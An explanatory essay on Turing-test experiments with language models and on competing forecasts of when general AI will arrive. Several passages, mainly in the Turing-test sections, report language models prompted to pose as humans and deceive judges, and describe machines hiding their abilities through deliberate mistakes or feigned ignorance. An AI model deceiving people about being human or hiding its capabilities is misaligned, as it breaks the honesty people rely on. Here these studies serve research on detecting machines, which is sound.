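Language models did much better. In 2023 a website called Human or Not let more than 1.5 million players chat with either a person or a language model. Players who met a model recognised it 60% of the time, below Turing's 70%. But the chats lasted only two minutes, and players had no person to compare the model with.

For *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2024) ran a more careful version with 500 people, after publishing their hypotheses. Each interrogator talked to one partner for five minutes. Interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human in 54% of conversations, GPT-3.5 in 50% and ELIZA in 22%. They judged real people to be human in only 67%.

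Such suspicious judges make Turing's mark easy to reach. If half the partners had been people and half ELIZA, the judges would have been right in (67 + 78) ÷ 2 = 72.5% of games, so ELIZA would have missed the mark by less than three points.

Turing's own format is harder for the machine because the judge compares it directly with a person. In earlier tests using this format, judges had correctly identified older language models more than 90% of the time. Jones and Bergen used it in a study they first released in March 2025, in which 126 psychology students in San Diego and 158 online workers played 1,023 games. The judge exchanged messages with a person and a machine side by side for up to five minutes, and the median game had eight messages.

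Some models received a short prompt that told them to convince the interrogator they were human and gave background such as recent news. Others also received the persona of a young introvert who knew internet culture and used slang. The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator picked the machine as the human.

| Machine | Prompt | Students | Online workers | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
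| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | Persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | Persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Short | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | Short | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | None | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | Short | 17% | 25% | 21% |

With the persona, both models met the 50% threshold, and judges chose GPT-4.5 over the real person almost three-quarters of the time. With the short prompt, both still exceeded Turing's 30% threshold overall, though not among the students.

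Jones and Bergen then repeated the test with 205 online workers and 15-minute games. Judges judged GPT-5 human 59% of the time, Llama 56% and ELIZA 17%, so the two language models passed again. But among online workers in the five-minute games, Llama had scored 65% and ELIZA 27%, so both did about ten points worse with more time. The drops could be due to chance, but if they are real, judges might be able to identify the models in a much longer interview.

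### Longer games and better-informed judges

*Cultural Competence in Context* (Segersven and Henttonen, 2026) reports longer games played in Finland in May 2026. Each of 36 judges put written questions to a person and to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, with no time limit, and games took 30 to 100 minutes. The researchers had publicly predicted that the model would fail, partly because its training data would contain relatively little Finnish. In the final verdicts, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. Colloquial Finnish misled many judges, who took it as the sign of a person in 23 assessments and were right in only two.

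These games were long but contained little conversation. Everyone judged and answered at the same time, and the average judge asked only about five questions. The sample is also small. If 17 of 33 judges were right, their true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 68%.

Judges may do better when they share something specific with the person they are looking for. The San Diego students, who could ask about campus life, mistook each machine for the human less often than the online workers did. In *Individual Turing Test* (2026), seven acquaintances of one person preferred that person's real replies to a model's imitations, while five strangers did not. Wellyanto et al. had 20 friends and colleagues of one researcher chat with both the researcher and an imitation built from ten years of messages. Thirteen identified the researcher, too few to rule out guessing.

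Jones and Bergen leave tests that last for hours, and tests with experts in AI or psychology as judges, to future work.

### How late Turing was

| Reading of the forecast | First met | Years after 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| A program fools 30% of judges at a public event | 2014, Eugene Goostman | 14 |
| Judges who meet the machine alone recognise it less than 70% of the time | 2023, Human or Not | 23 |
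| Judges who compare it with a person are right less than 70% of the time | 2025, GPT-4.5 and Llama | 25 |
| A program with about $10^9$ binary digits of storage does this | Not yet shown | – |

The third reading fits Turing's description of the game best. On that reading, his prediction took about 75 years to come true, rather than the fifty he expected.

The last row comes from the same sentence, in which Turing specified the computers' storage capacity. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters. At 16 binary digits each, they take up about $6.5 \times 10^{12}$ digits, roughly 6,500 times his figure.

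### The Kurzweil–Kapor bet

In 2002, Ray Kurzweil bet Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass a much stricter test by the end of 2029. The stakes totaled $20,000, to go to the winner's chosen charity. The Long Now Foundation administers the bet through its Long Bets service. Gwern's *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity* explains that all bets on the service are at even odds and that Long Bets invests the stakes until they are settled, so the charity may receive considerably more.

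Kurzweil relied on his projections of computing power. He also expected brain scans to show how to write the software, and thought a machine could then acquire knowledge by reading. Kapor replied that people have bodies and emotions, and that much of what they talk about depends on experience nobody can get from text.

The programs that now pass short tests were built by learning from text, without brain scans. The evidence for Kapor's objection is mixed. Segersven and Henttonen cite a test among rock climbers in which a language model got the slang and the facts right but couldn't talk convincingly about fear. In the San Diego study, however, asking about human experiences was one of the least effective ways to identify a machine, perhaps because people have written so much about being in love or feeling the wind on their faces.

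Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, sets out the rules. A committee with one member from each side, and a third whom those two choose, appoints three judges and three human "foils" whom the judges do not know. Each judge interviews the computer and all three foils by text for two hours each, which makes 24 hours of interviews. All four candidates may invent their life stories. The computer must then do two things:

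- convince at least two of the three judges that it is human
- achieve a median ranking for humanness at least as high as that of two of the three foils.

A session has at least three such trials, though the rules do not say how many the computer must win.

Both requirements are harder than Turing's forecast. If each judge independently has a probability $p$ of taking the computer for a person, the chance that at least two of the three do so is

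$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3$$

At Turing's 30%, that chance is only 22%. The ranking is demanding even for a perfect imitation. If the judges could not tell the computer from the foils and ranked the four candidates at random, the computer would have a 9 in 16 chance, or 56%, of meeting the second requirement, counting every possible set of rankings. A real person in its place would therefore fail 44% of the time. Kurzweil's one advantage is that he can call extra sessions before 2029 if he raises the money for them.

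### Why the odds differ

On 30 October 2025, 525 forecasters on Metaculus gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning, on Barnett's (2020) question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*. Traders on Manifold, where people bet mostly with play money, were much less sure. One market there stood at 60% in July 2025, and Manifold's *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version of the Turing test?* listed two other markets at 52% and 55% that November. On 10 June 2026, the largest market, created by Daniel Reeves, had 985 traders and stood at 54%.

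Traders may be thinking harder about how the bet will be settled. Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* pays out on Kurzweil only if the Long Now Foundation declares him the winner, so someone has to hold the test and a laboratory has to supply a suitable model. Traders also have to tie up their play money until the bet is settled, which can keep the price below the probability they believe is right. Tied-up money seems unlikely to explain a gap of 30 points, since anyone who trusted the 85% figure could expect to gain more than half their stake by buying at 54%.

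Metaculus' forecasts suggest that a question's wording matters more than the website. In October 2025 the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) was 10 May 2029, with a 75% chance by October 2033. Interpolating between those dates gives about 54% by the end of 2029, almost exactly Manifold's figure for the bet. The two Metaculus questions are not identical, and only 175 people answered the second. But it is hard to see why an AI should be so much less likely to pass a long adversarial test than one with Kurzweil's ranking rule, so the 85% is probably too high.

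In February 2025 the Metaculus forecast for the long test had been 4 December 2028. The date then moved later by five months, a period during which the San Diego results came out, so forecasters apparently did not treat success in a five-minute test as a sign that success in a two-hour test was close.

### Too capable or too honest

Turing expected a well-programmed machine to make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, because multiplying ten-digit numbers instantly would reveal that it was a machine. Jones and Bergen likewise instructed GPT-4 in their 2024 prompt not to seem too knowledgeable, especially about mathematics and languages. In their later study, judges who based their verdicts on a witness's lack of knowledge were among the most accurate.

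GPT-4.5 scored 36% with the short prompt and 73% with the persona, so a machine can fail because of how it behaves rather than what it can do. Jones and Bergen concluded that models could not easily infer what would seem human without guidance. The Finnish study casts some doubt on this for newer models. Segersven and Henttonen had the model write its own role prompt, which called for incomplete sentences, hesitations and forgotten details. They added only an instruction to match the length of the human's answer, which may also have helped.

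Companies also train chatbots to admit that they are machines. A commenter on Manifold's *AGI When?* argued that nobody will train a model to lie well enough to win the bet, so Kurzweil should lose under the rules as written. But GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 posed as people when researchers asked them to, without special training, and anyone can retrain an openly available model such as Llama. The objection is stronger against the bet than against Turing's forecast, because a model that would pass for human for five minutes could still give itself away over two hours.

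### Passing and general ability

Scores on the test are a poor measure of general ability. With the short prompt, GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, although GPT-4o can write working software and ELIZA can do little more than rearrange sentences. Some judges judged ELIZA to be human because they thought an AI would not be so rude. Judges made small talk in 61% of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%.

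GPT-4.5's score of 73% is also odd, since a machine cannot be more human than people are. It matched the judges' idea of a person better than the actual people did. Jones and Bergen suggest that the human players might have done as well if someone had told them to act like an introverted 19-year-old.

They also argue, fairly, that tricks of style cannot be the whole explanation, because the machine has to seem more human than at least half of its human rivals. A program that can chat with strangers about whatever they bring up does something hand-programmed systems failed to do for decades, and it could impersonate people in short exchanges online. But five minutes of small talk doesn't test the ability to carry out a long project or do physical work. A year after the San Diego results, OpenAI's agents were still failing at most research tasks of a few hours.

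A machine could also do most jobs, which is what most forecasters want to know about, and still fail the test because it is easy to recognise as a machine. *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), a letter published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, argues that the traditional test cannot reliably detect AGI and proposes a new "Turing-AGI Test". Surveys of researchers had already moved to definitions based on work. Some forecasting questions about general AI still include a two-hour adversarial Turing test, but only as one of several requirements.

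## 2020–2026: the dates now given for general AI and the deadlines already passed

In November 2026, published forecasts for general AI ranged from 2027 to 2050 and beyond. Forecasters often defined general AI differently, but some disagreed by about twenty years even when their definitions were similarly hard to meet. Enough earlier deadlines have passed to check the accuracy of a few of the people who set them.

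### The forecasts standing in November 2026

Metaculus has separate questions on "weakly general" AI and on general AI. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel about AGI in the spring. The AI Futures Project, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, revised its dates on 10 November (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). The investor Nathan Benaich ended his *State of AI Report 2026* with the prediction "AGI 2027".

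| Forecaster | What has to exist | Asked | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | AI researchers worth more to a company than the best human team without AI | November 2026 | Probably during 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | AI that can automate all white-collar work | November 2026 | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Benaich | "AGI", undefined | October 2026 | 2027 |
| Metaculus | "Weakly general" AI | October 2026 | September 2027 |
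| Metaculus | General AI | October 2026 | November 2030 |
| Superforecasters on the institute's panel | AGI | April–May 2026 | 2047 |
| Experts on the institute's panel | AGI | April–May 2026 | 2050 |

*AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean article on whether anyone will be able to grade Benaich's prediction, reports that the panel defines AGI as AI that outperforms the top tenth of professionals on 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. Benaich grades his own predictions every year and counted two of last year's ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. He requires a prediction to meet all its conditions, but "AGI 2027" has none to check.

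The panel's median date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree by 2100 that AGI exists. Multiplying that by the 50% chance of arrival by 2050 gives an overall chance of about 40%, so the year by which these experts think AGI is as likely as not is later than 2050. The AI researchers whom AI Impacts surveyed in December 2024 gave an earlier date, 2042, for a stricter standard.

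Company leaders mostly give earlier dates. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, meaning AI with intellectual abilities at least equal to those of Nobel Prize winners in most fields. In July 2025 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind told Lex Fridman there was about a 50% chance of AGI by 2030. He counts a system as AGI only if it has all the mental abilities that people have. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which is a target rather than a forecast.

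The best-known sceptics are less specific. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said in October 2025 that AGI, judged by when people would choose an AI agent over a human employee or intern, was about a decade away. Longterm Wiki, which stores copies of other pages, quotes him describing the bottleneck as "actually making it work". Yann LeCun gives no year, but told the French magazine Alliancy in September 2026 that large language models are not a viable path to human-level intelligence. Gary Marcus, however, made a testable bet with Miles Brundage in December 2024 that AI would not be able to do eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027.

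### Metaculus's two questions

When Metaculus opened its first question in January 2020, the title simply asked about "Artificial General Intelligence", but the criteria were modest. According to Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, a single system had to:

- pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize
- score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas
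- match a student at the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the US college entrance exam, after training on fewer than ten SAT papers
- learn to explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play.

Metaculus later changed the title to "weakly general AI". In August 2020 it added the harder question on general AI. *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of that question on another site, first requires the system to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test that allows images and audio. According to Alexander's summary of the other conditions, the system must also answer expert-level questions on any subject, pass programming interviews and assemble a construction kit.

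The table follows the median dates.

| When recorded | Weakly general AI | Wait | General AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2020 | About 2055 | 35 years | – |
| August 2020 | 2032 | 12 years | – |
| October 2021 | 2047 | 25 years | – |
| 12 April 2022 | 2036 | 14 years | – |
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 5 years | 2040 |
| March 2023 | About 2025 | 2 years | About 2033 |
| 30 October 2025 | October 2027 | 2 years | June 2033 |
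| 26 July 2026 | August 2028 | 2 years | October 2032 |
| 26 October 2026 | September 2027 | 10 months | November 2030 |

The forecast date first fell after the release of GPT-3 in mid-2020, which was good evidence that language models would keep improving. The rebound to 2047 is harder to justify. Readers discussing *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (2022) wondered whether forecasters had moved their dates later because no GPT-4 had appeared, but a year without a new flagship model is a weak reason to add 15 years.

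In April 2022 the date moved six years earlier within days and soon reached 2033. Google had just announced PaLM, a very large language model, OpenAI had announced the image generator DALL-E 2, and DeepMind had released its Chinchilla paper. But about 60 people joined the question in the same few days, increasing the number of forecasters by about a fifth. Some of the change may have come from newcomers who were already excited about AI, rather than from established forecasters changing their minds.

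In May 2022, DeepMind's Gato combined language and video games in a single system. One forecaster's main doubt had been whether anyone would bother to do this, and he moved his date from 2034 to 2026. The change was sensible given the question's criteria, but Gato was little evidence of when machines would do most human work. Ryan Carey had warned in the April discussion that the four tasks were "already almost solved" and would not be enough to automate all human work.

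Metaculus also tested whether forecasters could predict these movements. Its question *As of July 1 2022 when will top forecasters expect the first* (2020) asked what the forecast date for AGI would be on that day. The median answer was May 2035, with the middle half of the probability between May 2031 and October 2040. The actual forecast that day was June 2030. Forecasting closed in late April 2022, before Gato appeared, so part of the error came from later news.

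*The end of the world is getting nearer* (2022), a blog post, recorded a forecast date of 30 October 2027 as of 9 December 2022. A commenter on *Metaculus predicts weak AGI in 2 years and AGI in 10* calculated that the date had been moving earlier by 16 years per year since the start of 2022, and that AGI would arrive on 31 October 2023 if the trend continued. Another commenter pointed out that most of the movement had come in one steep drop and that the date had changed little since.

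Forecasters put weakly general AI about two years away in March 2023, and did so again in October 2025 and July 2026, though models improved enormously in between. They may have kept moving the date back because they were learning that nobody had much reason to run the tests that define it. Nobody has held a Loebner contest since 2019, and a model trained on much of the internet has almost certainly seen more than ten SAT papers.

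The date for general AI also moved later for a time. A February 2025 copy of Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) gave 4 April 2030. By October the date was more than three years later, and it was still April 2033 in a copy that Longterm Wiki stored in February 2026. AI was beating most forecasts of its test scores during this time, so forecasters were either reacting to something other than those scores or giving more weight to the robotics requirement.

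Between July and October 2026 both dates moved earlier again, by about one year and two years respectively. GPT-6 Astra and OpenAI's mathematics results both came out in those months. They were important evidence but were also very widely reported, so the timing doesn't show whether the evidence or the publicity moved the dates.

On 26 October 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave a 25% chance that weakly general AI had arrived by 23 September, a month earlier. This is possible because the answer will be the date when someone first described the successful system in public, even if the judges recognise it only later. Metaculus forecasters also expect superintelligent AI 28 months after weakly general AI, which would be January 2030, ten months before their date for general AI. Different people answered the two questions, and medians do not have to add up, so the two dates do not represent one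 coherent view.

### *AI 2027* and its revisions

In April 2025 Kokotajlo, Lifland, Alexander and two colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which an AI company automates first its programming and then its research, and creates superintelligence by the end of 2027. The story described the single course of events they thought most likely, not their median forecast. If a forecaster gives 2027 a 20% chance and each later year a slightly lower one, her most likely year is 2027 but her median is around 2029 or 2030. According to Longterm Wiki, the group complained that newspapers later compared its old most likely dates with its new medians and so exaggerated how far it had pushed back its forecast.

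FutureSearch, a forecasting company that helped produce the scenario's timeline, predicted that superhuman AI programmers would take about three times as long to develop as the other forecasters expected.

The scenario predicted that AI agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified and 65% on OSWorld by the middle of 2025. By the end of that year the best scores were 80.9% and 72.6%, so the programming forecast was too high and the computer-use forecast was at most a few months early. The scenario's forecast of AI company earnings was too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, notes that it predicted the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. He also cites an August estimate by the scenario's writers that events had moved 70–90% as fast as in the story.

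The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. Much of the change came from assuming that AI would speed up AI research less in the period before it could do all the coding. In August, the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates slightly earlier.

Then METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about 1.9 times as fast as before, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the increase. The AI Futures Project translated this into a speedup of 1.7 from AI alone, which is roughly

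$$1 + 0.8 \times (1.9 - 1) \approx 1.7$$

Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had put the chance of a speedup that large by November 2026 below 4%. The group's biggest mistake now looked to be the assumption it had weakened a year earlier. Lifland and colleagues used several methods to re-estimate when the superhuman AI researcher would arrive.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
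| Extend recent gains in AI's judgement about which experiments to run | July or September 2027 |
| Extend what staff report about how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend how much research speed rises with each point on Epoch AI's capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Run the full model and keep only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

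The last date moves later if the runs must also match a speedup of 1.2 in May 2026. The agreement among these methods is less impressive than it seems, because they mostly extend the same short period of unusually fast progress, and several depend on data from one company. METR would not have been surprised by a true overall speedup anywhere from 1.3 to 3. If the overall speedup was 1.3, the same calculation gives a speedup from AI of about 1.2, the figure the group uses for May, and most of the reason to revise the forecast disappears.

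Other close observers changed their forecasts less. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He would be surprised, though, not to see something close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down. He also thinks some people are treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome when it is only a real possibility.

The group's forecast for 2027 assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, but the group is calling for one. If companies or governments follow that advice, no one will be able to tell whether the forecast was right.

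### Leaders and sceptics with deadlines behind them

In July 2020 Elon Musk predicted AI "vastly smarter" than people in less than five years, and in March 2024 he wrote that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the next year. Both deadlines fell in 2025, so he had not pushed the date back between the two predictions. The year ended without such a system. In March 2026 OpenAI's agents completed only 13% of its four-to-eight-hour research tasks without help, though a competent human researcher could do those tasks. Marcus, who publicly offered Musk a $1 million bet in 2024, was right about the 2025 deadline.

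Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said at the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and perhaps essentially all of it in twelve. He added that programmers would still specify what the code was for and make the design decisions. He was right that AI's share would rise very quickly, but for the software industry as a whole the forecast clearly failed. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026) cites later estimates of around 25–30% at major companies. The forecast came closer at Anthropic itself, but still missed its deadline. The company's own report *When AI builds itself* says Claude wrote over 80% of the code merged there in May 2026, fourteen months after the forecast.

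That fits Todd's broader comparison of forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress, which found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders mostly overestimated it a little. Todd suggests reading a leader's "six months" as six to 18 months. This rule is based on a period when progress was faster than its long-run average, so it may make people who always expect rapid progress look more accurate than they are. Todd also notes that most forecasters, himself included, were right to expect no large effects on GDP or employment yet.

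Some sceptics' claims have fared badly too. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted rapid advances in mathematics, and Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of seven that each carry a $1 million award. Todd had put the chance of such a solution by the end of 2027 at only 7%, and the AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 had expected one in about 2054. Mathematicians may need years to validate the solution, but by October AI had apparently solved hundreds of other open problems.

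Lists of failed predictions are a poor guide to how often forecasters are right. Keenable's list has 44 missed predictions from 30 people and deliberately leaves out successes, so it can't be used to calculate a success rate. Only two of the 44 were too pessimistic. That may partly reflect how sceptics write, since "this approach will never work" has no deadline to miss. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) does include successes, and one of its five settled forecasts came true, but its publisher, AI Forecast Ledger, chose attention-grabbing forecasts.

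Such collections are useful for finding statements but unreliable about what the statements meant. Keenable lists the roboticist Rodney Brooks as having wrongly predicted that the deep-learning era would end by 2020. In January 2018, Brooks wrote that by 2020 the popular press would start running stories saying that the era was over. The same list includes David Levy because he lost later extensions of his chess bet, although he won the original bet in 1978. The Ledger marks Sam Altman's forecast about AI agents joining the workforce in 2025 as missed, although he wrote only that this "may" happen.

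### Claims that AGI has arrived

A few researchers have said that AGI already exists. In March 2023 a team at Microsoft wrote that GPT-4 could reasonably be viewed as an early but incomplete version of it. Later that year Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in *Noema* magazine that the leading language models were already AGI because they could handle a wide range of subjects and tasks, though imperfectly.

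The argument returned when OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Much of it concerned ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a program must work out the rules of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve. OpenAI said Astra saturated the test. ARC Prize, which runs the test, measured a score of 99.9% when Astra used memory-management features designed by OpenAI, but 62.7% in the standard set-up it uses to compare models. ARC Prize said it was not claiming Astra was AGI. The Spanish newspaper *Expansión* reported Marcus's disagreement in an article headlined "AGI has arrived".

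Both scores were far above the roughly 0.5% that the best model had scored on the same test in the spring. But solving new puzzles is only one part of any definition in this section's first table. Nobody has shown that Astra can outperform the top tenth of professionals on 90% of non-physical work, and Metaculus had not resolved even its weaker question by late October. Astra does easily meet Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition, as models from 2023 did, so most of the dispute is about what "general AI" means.

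The term "AGI" has had financial consequences because some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on whether OpenAI had achieved AGI. Under a deal the companies announced in October 2025, an independent panel of experts had to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had done so.

### What the public expects

The best comparison of public and researcher forecasts is a few years old. In June 2018, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked 2,000 American adults about machines able to do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median person. The median respondent gave a 54% chance that such machines would exist by 2028. When Zhang's team put a very similar definition to AI researchers in late 2019, they gave a 50% chance by 2060. In Walsh's survey, readers of a news article also gave an earlier date than specialists did.

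On narrower questions about AI in forecasting and difficult mathematics, members of the public on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected slower progress than the experts did. This seems inconsistent with expecting general AI soon. One explanation is that people who have never considered a question often say "fifty-fifty" when they mean that they don't know, and 54% is close to that. Another is that many respondents imagine something like a very good chatbot when they hear about machines doing most tasks, but take a question about a named exam literally.

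### Why the dates differ

Definitions explain less of the difference between forecasts than one might expect. Metaculus's date for general AI is twenty years earlier than the Forecasting Research Institute's, even though only the Metaculus definition requires robotic skill. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, working in the same organisation and looking at the same data, reach very different conclusions.

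The type of evidence required may matter more than the breadth of the definition. A system can meet all of Metaculus's conditions except the construction kit by doing well on tests. The institute's panel had to consider whole occupations, including work that no test covers. Someone who expects high scores to lead quickly to useful work should give similar dates for both. Naam does not expect this, and criticises the AI Futures Project's forecasts because OpenAI's agents improved much more slowly at real research between June and October 2026 than those forecasts implied.

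An even larger disagreement is about whether AI will speed up its own development. Suppose two forecasters agree that general AI is twenty years away at today's pace of research. One expects the pace to stay the same, so she says twenty years. The other expects it to double every year. After $t$ years, the amount of progress, measured in years at today's pace, is

$$\int_0^t 2^s\,ds = \frac{2^t - 1}{\ln 2}$$

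This reaches twenty when $t \approx 3.9$. They agree about how much work remains, but their dates are 16 years apart. The International AI Safety Report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), says that progress up to 2030 could plausibly stall, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically, for example because AI speeds up AI research.

Researchers' views on this differ partly by where they work. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. The sample is small and selective, since the team invited 182 people and found some of them by searching for papers on self-improving AI. Company researchers may be better informed, because they see new models months before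 outsiders do, but they may also be biased, because their firms' value depends on rapid progress. One interviewee, a startup founder, said the laboratories need to raise another $20 billion every year and manage investors' expectations.

Other forecasters have interests too. The AI Futures Project wants governments and companies to slow AI down, and early dates make that case more urgent. LeCun left Meta to start a company built on an alternative to language models, so he benefits if investors think language models are a dead end. These interests are reasons to check a forecast carefully, but they do not show which way it is wrong. In Todd's comparison, the company leaders had the most obvious financial reason to exaggerate, yet their forecasts were more accurate than the superforecasters'.
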